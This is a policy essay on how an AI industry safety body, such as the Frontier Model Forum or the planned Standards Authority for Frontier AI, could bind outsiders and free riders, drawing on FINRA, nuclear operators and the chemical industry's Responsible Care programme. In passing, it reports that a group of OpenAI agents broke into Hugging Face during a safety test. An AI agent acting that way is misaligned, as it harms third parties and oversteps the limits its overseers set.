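# How an AI industry safety body could bind outsiders and free riders

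## Industry safety bodies and who is outside the AI ones

An industry safety body sets safety rules for the firms in an industry and checks whether they comply. The firms fund it and largely run it. Securities trading, nuclear power and the chemical industry all have one. Such bodies often begin after an accident or a scandal, when firms expect that the government will otherwise write the rules, or that the next failure at one company will damage the rest. In AI, several of the largest developers have run a small joint organisation since 2023, and three of them were planning a stronger one in the autumn of 2026.

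The simplest industry safety body is a voluntary club. A firm must accept the rules to stay in the club, and can leave if they become too burdensome. The heaviest penalty a club can impose on its own is usually expulsion, after which the rules no longer apply to the firm. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body whose rules bind its members by law, under the supervision of a government agency. An SRO can fine a member or bar it from the trade. Where the law also makes membership compulsory for a certain business, a firm that resigns can no longer do that business.

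An outsider is a firm whose conduct matters to the body's purpose but which isn't bound by its rules. A free rider is an outsider that also benefits from what the body produces, such as public trust or lighter regulation, without contributing to it. For example, an American startup that sells a chatbot to hospitals benefits if testing by the larger labs keeps the public calm and legislators inactive. If the startup contributes nothing to that testing, it is a free rider. A Chinese lab that sells only in China is also an outsider, but it is hardly a free rider because American public opinion has little effect on it.

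A safety body can put pressure on a free rider, which has something to lose, by keeping useful information for members or persuading customers to ask for proof of membership. The body has nothing to withhold from a firm that gets nothing from it, so pressure on that firm has to come from a gatekeeper, a party whose consent or service the firm needs in order to operate, such as a licensing agency, an insurer or a cloud provider.

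AI industry safety bodies are usually compared with three older bodies. One is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join.

US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body, in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. INPO evaluates how well each plant operates. No statute requires utilities to join, but every operator of a commercial US nuclear plant is a member.

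WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, was founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and does similar work internationally. No law or insurer backs it. Its main tool is peer review, in which a team drawn largely from other members inspects one member's operations.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest thing AI has to such a body so far is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the announcements listed in the Forum's *Publications* show no new members since. The Forum's executive director named the same six firms in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

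The Frontier Model Forum's members are mostly frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many laws and proposals define the frontier by a training compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, for example 10^26. The Forum's *Our mission* instead counts a model as frontier for membership purposes if it outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. In December 2026, the bar is therefore the best widely used model of December 2025. A lab half a year behind the leaders would clear it, and the Forum says it made the definition broad to include more firms that could contribute.

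So capability is not what keeps most outsiders out. The other conditions, listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, are more demanding. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must show that it has a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and independent research, take part in the Forum's activities, and commit to at least three years of financial support. A firm that meets these conditions has already done much of what a safety body would want from it. But a safety body would most want to reach the sort of firm that thinks the risks are exaggerated, and such a firm cannot honestly make the required acknowledgement.

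The Forum asks little of its members once they join. Their fees fund it, and their representatives sit on its operating board. It publishes guidance on matters such as safety testing and the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and it does not lobby. Meserole told the subcommittee that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, a small sum for companies of this size. Its three stated mandates concern best practice, research and information sharing. None includes inspecting members' models or penalising members that ignore the guidance. By the definition at the start of this section, the Forum is only partly a safety body, because it suggests rules but does not check compliance.

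The Frontier Model Forum's most substantial joint project is a March 2025 agreement to share information. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members tell one another about flaws in models, such as new ways to get round their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. All six members have signed. Anyone can read the Forum's guidance documents for free, so a competitor can follow its advice on testing without helping to fund it. The private warnings go to members, which gives outside firms at least one selfish reason to apply, but no seventh member had joined by September 2026.

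### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, half of the Forum's membership, want something stronger. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA instead of a new federal agency. It would test the most powerful systems before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because testing on that scale requires world-class staff and a great deal of computing power. By 17 July, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also published plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*,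 found that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

The companies first hoped for a body that included the government. The fullest public account is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by the technology publication The Information. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, differs slightly in emphasis, reporting that the draft order did not win enough support inside the administration.

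Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a safety standards body when Amodei publicly called, on 12 September, for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). No launch had been reported by 5 December 2026, so SAFA is still a plan.

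李 lists four tasks that the plan gives SAFA. It would support third-party testing of models before release. It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, an issue that became pressing when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used online library of AI models, during a safety test. It would spell out what the labs must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made. And it would set the qualifications for outside auditors.

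It is undecided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this work. Part of the working group doubts that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and wants to supplement CAISI's work, but nobody has settled who would do what.

The people under discussion to lead SAFA come from both political camps. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, are possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. People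 of this standing might give SAFA some influence in Washington, but not the legal authority that the executive order could have given it.

That authority is the main difference between FINRA and SAFA. SAFA would do several of the things FINRA does, but 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes its standards as voluntary, and Stan notes that its founders have not set out any enforcement powers. No agency would supervise it and no law would require anyone to join, so it would start as a voluntary club with more demanding rules than the Forum's.

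Its membership is just as unsettled. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably stay outside the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. It is hard to see how the standards would apply to a company that has not joined, unless a customer or a government agency insisted on them. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, are not among the three founders either, and it is unclear from the published reports whether they will take part.

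Some of the firms outside object to the project itself. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed who should write them and who should get a seat. Others fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who would have little say in the standards. The worry is reasonable, since three competitors would decide what a fourth must do before it may call its product safe. This arrangement also makes it harder to recruit other firms, because a firm that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to accept them. A person who had worked with the Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution without solving the underlying problem.

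### Four kinds of outsider

Besides the two bodies, there are non-binding pledges, which show what a firm is willing to sign. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more signed later. They promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below a stated limit. In December 2024, a group of Chinese firms signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments under China's AI Industry Alliance. The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and others promised to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

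An American body's first concern is large domestic labs that refuse to take part, and Meta is the clearest case. It belongs to the Forum, which requires little of its members, and has signed the information-sharing agreement. But Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for a voluntary government review that OpenAI, Google and others had already accepted.

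SpaceX is a less certain case. Its AI division, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and now trades as SpaceXSI (*Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network*, 2026). It has never joined the Forum, but Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace of development, so its absence may not reflect opposition.

Startups have fewer staff and less money to spend on compliance. Two examples are Cohere and Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025.

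Developers of open-weights models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the models. Rules for the developer therefore cover only part of the risk. Much also depends on deployers, the firms that offer a model to users or run it in their own business, whether or not they trained it.

Foreign labs answer to other governments, so an American body would probably need a reciprocal arrangement to reach them, in which each country tests its own firms' models and accepts the other's approvals.

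Several firms fall into two groups or more. Mistral, for example, is a French company that publishes open-weights models.

| Kind of outsider | Firms | Bodies and pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Large domestic labs that refuse | Meta | Frontier Model Forum, Seoul commitments, White House Accord |
| | SpaceX (possibly) | Seoul commitments (as xAI), White House Accord |
| Startups | Cohere (also foreign) | Seoul commitments |
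| | Thinking Machines Lab | None of those above |
| Open-weights developers | Nvidia | Seoul commitments, White House Accord |
| | Mistral (also foreign) | Seoul commitments |
| Foreign labs | DeepSeek and Alibaba, China (both also open-weights) | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
| | Zhipu, China (also open-weights) | Seoul commitments, Chinese AI Safety Commitments |

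## Deciding which outsiders have to be brought in

A safety body can work without most of the firms in its industry. In the 1990s the main safety programme of the US chemical industry covered only about one firm in ten, but its members made more than half of the industry's output. The harm that non-members can do therefore matters more than the number of members when judging whether a body reaches far enough.

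Outsiders can do harm in three ways. They can free ride on a reputation that members work to maintain. They can sell more cheaply or release products sooner, pushing members to cut corners to keep up. They can also cause the kind of accident the body exists to prevent.

### Free riding, undercutting and accidents

Free riding is possible because the public often cannot tell one firm in an industry from another. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that other chemical companies' shares lost value too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant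 distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole.

Firms in an industry share a reputation, so a firm that spends money on safety improves it for everyone, and a firm that spends nothing benefits just as much. Members resent this, but it is rarely a good reason to pursue a particular outsider. Lenox found that free riders in the chemical industry tended to be small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and he doubts that their absence from the industry's programme worried the public much. He thinks the programme would probably have collapsed if Dow or DuPont had left. A free rider matters if it is so prominent that the public judges the industry by it, or if there are so many others that the remaining members give up.

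An outsider can undercut members only if it competes for their customers. If safety work brings a firm no financial benefit, rivals that skip the work can charge less and eventually drive the firm out of the market. In AI, the time spent on safety work may hurt a firm more than the expense. A lab that holds a model back for a month of testing can lose customers to a lab that releases a similar model at once. A startup whose product doesn't compete with any member's does not create this pressure, however careless it is.

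An outsider can cause an accident even if it shares no reputation or customers with the members. A Chinese lab that sells only in China, for example, could still build a model that does damage elsewhere. Whether such a firm has to be brought in depends on how likely it is to cause a disaster and how much joining would reduce that likelihood.

### When a firm joins

A firm has three possible reasons to join a safety body. Joining makes an industry-wide disaster a little less likely, and the firm would bear part of the cost of that disaster. Members may also get benefits that outsiders do not. Finally, a gatekeeper may shut out firms that stay away. The firm joins if these add up to more than the cost:

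*rL + B + qS > C*

Here *r* is how much the firm's joining reduces the yearly chance of a disaster, and *L* is the firm's loss if one happens. *B* is the yearly value of members-only benefits. *q* is the yearly chance that a gatekeeper shuts the firm out if it does not join, *S* is its loss if that happens, and *C* is the yearly cost of membership.

The first term is seldom enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms and membership costs each of them $20 million a year. Each firm that joins cuts the yearly chance of an industry-wide shutdown by 0.1 percentage points, and a shutdown would cost every firm $5 billion. One firm's joining is then worth $5 million a year (0.1% of $5 billion) to each of the ten firms, or $50 million in total. But the firm that joins pays the full $20 million and gets only $5 million back, so something else would have to make up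 the other $15 million for it to break even.

If all ten firms join, each gets $50 million of protection for $20 million and is better off than with no body. But a firm that then drops out keeps $45 million of protection and pays nothing, so every firm would prefer to stay out while the others join.

Such a group can hold together without outside help if it has a very large member or if its members fear that the body will collapse. A firm that would lose more than $20 billion in a shutdown gains more from its own reduced risk than it pays in membership fees, whatever the others do. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, cite theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of firms keep a programme going even though others free ride. Suppose the body in the invented example would fold with fewer than five members. With exactly five, each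 member pays $20 million for $25 million of protection. A member that left would save its fee but lose all the protection, so it stays. The five outsiders get the same protection for free, and the body is stable at half the size it should be.

Each of the other five needs another $15 million in incentives to join. Some of that can come from benefits reserved for members, such as the private warnings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange. The rest can come from the threat of being shut out. For example, a 3% yearly chance of losing $500 million of business is an expected loss of $15 million a year.

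Members cannot easily make that threat themselves. Lenox points out that US antitrust law does not allow competitors to organise a boycott or raise a rival's costs together. Expulsion also has no effect on a firm that never joined. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulatory organizations for AI, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on what such bodies can do. Aidan Gomez has accused the leading labs of forming a cartel, which suggests that a rival would raise the issue quickly. The threat is safer coming from a government agency, an insurer or a large customer with its own reasons for insisting on membership.

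A firm's decision also depends on its own estimate of *r*. If a lab's managers think the risks are exaggerated, they will put *r* close to zero, and better evidence about accidents might then do more to change their minds than a lower fee.

### How much risk the last outsider carries

In the first example, every firm that joined was equally useful. A second invented example, again with ten firms, shows how much risk can remain when nearly all of them have joined. Each member has a 0.2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, each outsider has a 2% chance, and accidents at different firms are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 minus the chance that all ten firms avoid an accident. With nine members and one outsider, that is 1 − (0.998⁹ × 0.98), or about 3.75%.

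| Firms outside | Yearly chance of at least one accident | Outsiders' share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | All |
| 5 | 10.5% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 71% |
| 1 | 3.75% | 53% |
| 0 | 2.0% | None |

When nine of the ten firms have joined the body, the risk has fallen by about four fifths, and the one firm still outside accounts for about half of what remains. Recruiting it would cut the risk by nearly 1.8 points, slightly more than recruiting the first firm did. It will probably also be the hardest to recruit, because the willing firms joined earlier.

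If a serious accident led to the $5 billion shutdown in the first example, joining would be worth almost $90 million a year to this last firm, far more than the $20 million fee. A firm that still refuses may not believe these figures, or may expect membership to cost much more than the fee, for example by delaying products. It may also have less to lose. A company worth $500 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage it does to others, so the same reduction in risk is worth less than $9 million a year to its owners.

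The result depends heavily on the gap between 0.2% and 2%. An outsider that already runs a 0.2% risk, because it is careful or because its products cannot do much damage, can stay outside without making anyone less safe. An outsider with a 17% risk would put the total back above 18%, as high as before the body existed, even if all nine other firms were members. The result also holds only if joining makes a firm safer, which the chemical industry's experience puts in doubt.

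### Which firms joined Responsible Care, and what it changed

The US chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 to repair the industry's reputation after the Bhopal disaster. Every member had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and submitted a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

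King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed about 1,500 firms with 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. 130 of these firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did in 1996.

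Large firms, firms that made mostly chemicals and firms with well-known names were more likely to belong. This fits the joining condition, since these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox suggest that such firms valued membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident they could cite it as evidence that they had followed accepted practice.

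Members did not clean up faster than other firms. In one statistical model they improved more slowly. In another, which compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half, but the pace picked up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox think the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it, which could explain why those firms began to improve faster.

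The main weakness of the study is that firms chose whether to join. Perhaps the firms that found it hardest to cut pollution were the ones that joined, and they would have done even worse alone. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of its methods uses a firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but its plant in Louisiana has no new reason to pollute less. Any change at the Louisiana plant is then more likely to be an effect of membership. The paper found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

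Membership may, however, have reduced accidents. In slides titled *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked at 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants. After correcting for the kind of firm that joins, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. The estimate deserves some caution because it is significant only at the 10% level and implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as outsiders' plants.

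Their explanation for the difference is still useful to anyone designing a safety body. Accidents cost the firm itself money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them fairly cheaply by being more attentive. Cutting pollution takes new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. On this view, a voluntary club is better at reminding firms of their own interests than at getting them to act against those interests.

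Stricter admission and expulsion may improve the mix of members. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting the worst polluters had expelled members in the past. Lenox and Nash could only speculate that the expulsions explained the difference, because they had just four programmes to compare.

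A safety body, though, most needs risky firms as members, provided that membership changes what they do. If it doesn't, all ten firms in the second example could join and the yearly chance of an accident would still be 18%.

The chemical industry tightened its programme. An industry representative replied to the research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members also had to be certified by an outside auditor. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness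 of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) looked at emissions, which plants release every year, and found no discernible effect there either. An outside check that a company has a management system seems to do little if nobody sets a limit on its accidents or emissions.

Members did get something in return for joining. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that the federal workplace safety agency carried out fewer planned inspections at members' plants, although the overall chance of an inspection was no lower. The joining condition calls for this kind of members-only benefit. But it is risky to offer before anyone has shown that members are safer, because inspectors may then inspect less often the plants that most need it.

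Programmes run by governments have had similar trouble. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, found that most polluting firms stay out and that even the successful programmes have small effects. Such programmes work best when regulators can check members' claims and compulsory rules are a real prospect. *Government Clubs*, by the same authors, analyses programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency and predicts low participation in all but the most inconsequential ones, because the agency has little to offer. The Frontier Model Forum has asked little of its members and still has only six, so the more demanding Standards Authority for Frontier AI should not count on volunteers.

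### Where AI differs from chemicals

Pollution adds up across plants, so a programme that improves the average firm does some good even if several firms ignore it. But some of the worst AI accidents would come from a single model capable enough to help with a biological weapon or break into critical systems. A safety body could therefore cover 95% of the industry's sales and still miss most of the danger. It would do better to identify which firms have, or will soon have, such models, and check how many are members.

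The list of firms that have to be brought in changes quickly. An AI lab that is harmless this year may train a much more capable model next year, whereas a chemical plant that makes paint does not start making nerve gas because the technology has improved. A body that leaves a firm alone because its models are weak needs a way to notice when they no longer are, and the firm may be less willing to join once it has a strong product to protect.

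Undercutting is probably worse in AI too, because being first with a new capability is worth so much. In the second example, suppose the one outsider releases its models so quickly that the nine members shorten their own tests to keep up, and each member's yearly risk rises from 0.2% to 1%. The chance of an accident goes from 3.75% to about 10.5%, the same as if five firms had stayed out. Most of the risk then comes from the members, so an outsider can defeat the body's purpose without ever having an accident itself.

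Outside researchers could also find it harder to detect a safety body's failure in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of risk for every developer, so if a safety body's members are no safer than outsiders, it may take a long time for anyone to find out.

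The incentive to free ride is weaker in frontier AI than among 1,500 chemical companies, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier and each has a great deal to lose if a disaster leads governments to shut the industry down. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are fairly hopeful about voluntary bodies for AI, drawing on aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups have been important to safety. But King and Lenox note that the nuclear operators in INPO faced little competition from one another and had a strong regulator behind them. The leading AI labs compete hard, and the planned Standards Authority would have no regulator behind it.

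For an American body, the most urgent outsider is a large lab at or near the frontier that competes with members, since it can cause an accident and also push members into rushing. A foreign lab with equally capable models is about as dangerous, but harder to put pressure on. The priority of an open-weights developer depends on the strongest model it has published, because it cannot recall that model. A startup that only builds products on a member's model can usually be brought in later. It free rides on the member's testing, but the member can monitor how it uses the model and cut off its access.

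## How statute brought brokers into FINRA

The law now requires brokers to join FINRA, but Congress took 45 years to create that requirement. Until 1983, the industry's main self-regulatory body relied on members' commercial advantage over non-members to attract firms, and from the 1960s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) itself supervised those that stayed out.

Brokers trade securities for customers, while dealers trade for themselves. Most firms do both, and people often call either kind a broker.

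### The dealer discount

In the 1930s, shares and bonds traded either on stock exchanges, which could discipline their members, or "over the counter", where dealers around the country bargained with one another by telephone and post. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and put the exchanges under its supervision, but over-the-counter dealers had no similar body to discipline them. According to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023), Congress has historically favoured self-regulation in this industry partly because regulating its inner workings from Washington looked too expensive.

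The U.S. Congress (1938) therefore passed the Maloney Act, which let over-the-counter brokers form associations and register them with the SEC. A congressional paper on the bill, held by the SEC Historical Society (1938), called them "voluntary associations". The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. It became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

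Brokers did not have to join the NASD. But section 15A(i), which the Maloney Act added to the 1934 law, let an association bar its members from dealing with "any nonmember broker or dealer" except at the prices and on the terms they gave the general public, and the NASD adopted such a rule.

To see what this could cost a firm, suppose a company issues bonds that the public can buy for $1,000 each. The firms that bring the issue to market sell the bonds to other members for $985, so a member earns $15 on each bond it resells. A non-member pays $1,000, as the public does, and can't resell at a higher price because its customers would go to a member instead. If it would have sold 10,000 of these bonds a year as a member, staying out costs it $150,000 a year.

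The discount was probably worth far more than the membership fee to a dealer that regularly bought from other dealers. It also became more valuable as the NASD grew. Non-members could still give one another discounts, but each firm that joined the NASD left them with fewer trading partners.

Competitors that treat an outsider this way would normally risk violating antitrust law. The Maloney Act also dealt with that risk through section 15A(n), which made the new provisions prevail over any conflicting federal law then in force.

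In return, Congress made the power harder to abuse. An association had to admit any over-the-counter broker without a serious disciplinary record, unless the SEC agreed to a narrower membership. It couldn't fix prices or commissions, and it had to give members a fair say in its rules and choice of officers. A firm that the association turned away or punished could appeal to the SEC, which could order the association to admit the firm or reduce the penalty. The SEC could also remove officers who wilfully failed to enforce the association's rules, and it could cancel the rules themselves. Some of these conditions protected outsiders from a cartel, while the SEC's power over officers protected investors from a body that was too lenient with its own members.

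The discount put no pressure on firms that didn't buy from other dealers. A company that sold shares in its own mutual fund directly to savers had no discount to lose, and neither did a firm that sold stakes in oil wells on behalf of the driller. The rule also didn't cover brokers that traded only on exchanges, or dealers that handled only commercial paper and similar short-term business debt.

Missing these firms was a problem because many of them sold directly to the public, and their customers were often less able to protect themselves than professional dealers were. Expulsion was also a weak threat to these firms. It could ruin a dealer that depended on discounts, but a firm that sold only its own fund could carry on much as before.

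### Direct regulation of non-members

The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 closed much of the gap without making anyone join the NASD. A registered broker outside the NASD could keep trading over the counter only if the firm and its staff met the SEC's standards of training and experience. The SEC could also write rules of conduct for these firms and charge them fees to cover the extra work. The programme became known as SECO, short for "SEC only".

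Under SECO, the SEC had to do for a minority of brokers most of what the NASD already did for the rest. The SEC set qualifications and fees in 1965, was still amending its SECO rules in 1976, and also had to inspect the firms. Fees could pay for staff, but they couldn't easily give the SEC the close knowledge of the trade that had been one of Congress's reasons for preferring self-regulation.

The programme also let a firm choose its regulator. A broker that disliked the NASD's rules and had little need for the dealer discount could resign and be regulated by the SEC instead. If one regulator is cheaper or more lenient, the firms that most need supervision tend to choose it. The SEC therefore had to keep its rules roughly similar to those of the NASD, a private body that it also supervised.

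Congress made NASD membership compulsory in June 1983, and the SEC abolished SECO that November. Under SECO, non-members had been paying fees and following conduct rules for almost two decades. This probably made compulsory membership easier to introduce, since the law mainly changed who supervised them. The NASD also had 44 years of experience by then, and most of the industry already belonged to it.

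### Registration, membership and expulsion

Three provisions of the Exchange Act now together bring brokers into FINRA. The first, Section 15(a)(1) (official text on GovInfo), bars a broker or dealer from using the mail or any other means of interstate commerce to trade securities unless it has registered with the SEC. The main exception is for firms that do all their business within one state and use no national exchange.

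Under Section 15(b), a broker's registration takes effect only once the firm has joined a registered association (U.S. Code, 2017). A firm that trades solely on one exchange can join that exchange instead.

Section 15(b)(8) applies from then on. A registered broker may not carry out a securities transaction, or try to bring one about, unless it belongs to a registered association or trades solely on an exchange of which it is a member. The provision covers every kind of security except commercial paper, bankers' acceptances and commercial bills. It doesn't mention FINRA by name, but the SEC describes FINRA as the only registered association, so there is no more lenient body for a broker to join. (The National Futures Association holds a limited registration for firms that trade futures on securities.)

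A broker that loses its membership therefore loses the right to do most of its business, even if it is still registered with the SEC. By contrast, a chemical company expelled from its industry's trade association could go on making chemicals. The 1938 Act also made it hard for an expelled firm to start again under a new name. An association needed the SEC's approval to admit a firm if any of the firm's partners, officers, directors or branch managers, or anyone who controlled it, was still expelled or suspended for serious misconduct.

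FINRA also controls which individuals can work as brokers. A person who sells securities to the public must register with FINRA, usually after passing its exams, and FINRA can bar that person from working for any member firm.

FINRA's power over brokers has drawn constitutional challenges because FINRA is a private body. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

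### An exemption for floor traders

Section 15(b)(9) lets the SEC exempt brokers from compulsory membership if doing so is consistent with the public interest and investor protection. The best-known exemption, Rule 15b9-1, was sensible at first but became a large gap in the membership requirement.

The rule dates from 1965. Some brokers worked on the floor of a stock exchange and also earned small sums from over-the-counter trades. Their exchange already supervised them, so a second regulator seemed excessive. The SEC therefore exempted any exchange member that held no customer accounts and had no more than $1,000 a year in gross income from trades outside its own exchange.

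In 1976 the SEC stopped counting income towards the $1,000 limit if a dealer earned it by trading for its own account through another registered broker. This suited a floor trader who occasionally bought shares on a different exchange, but it also let a firm without customers trade any amount away from its own exchange. The exemption remained when membership became compulsory in 1983.

Trading then moved off the exchange floors. By 2023 there were 24 registered exchanges and many private trading venues, nearly all electronic. Proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, used fast computers to buy and sell on all of them. Such a firm could join a single exchange and do much of its trading elsewhere without joining FINRA.

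The SEC found that 64 registered brokers belonged to an exchange but not to FINRA in April 2023. Of these, 22 belonged to just one exchange and 18 to more than ten. The firms that traded shares traded $405 billion off exchanges that month, or 5.6% of all off-exchange trading in listed shares. They traded another $262 billion on exchanges they didn't belong to.

Counting firms would have been a misleading way to measure the gap. FINRA had more than 3,000 members, so the 64 firms outside it made up only about 2% of the combined total. Their number had fallen from 73 in September 2022, but their share of off-exchange trading had risen from 5.1%. One firm did $222 billion of off-exchange business in April 2023, more than half of the group's total, so the gap would have shrunk by more than half if that firm alone had joined.

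US government bonds were a more serious problem because they don't trade on exchanges. A proprietary firm's exchange did not directly supervise this trading, and FINRA had no authority over it. Seven such firms traded more than $6 trillion of these bonds in 2022, about 3.7% of the volume in FINRA's reporting system. Non-members didn't have to report their trades to that system, so FINRA learned of a trade only if a member involved in it reported it.

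### Closing the gap

In March 2015 the SEC proposed narrowing the exemption. It re-proposed the change in July 2022 and adopted it in August 2023, and firms had until 6 September 2024 to comply.

Trading firms such as Virtu and PEAK6 opposed the change, as did the exchange operator Cboe. They argued that FINRA would repeat work the exchanges already did, since exchanges could examine their own members and hire FINRA by contract to help. Regulators could also now follow orders from one market to another through a new database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. The opponents therefore argued that FINRA membership would add expense without giving regulators new information.

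FINRA and the SEC replied that access to the data gave FINRA no authority to act on it. If FINRA saw suspicious trading by a non-member, it could not open its own investigation or punish the firm under its own rules. When FINRA worked for an exchange under contract, the exchange kept the final decision and could end the contract. A firm that belonged to several exchanges might face different rules, or different readings of the same rule. The contracts also didn't cover government bonds.

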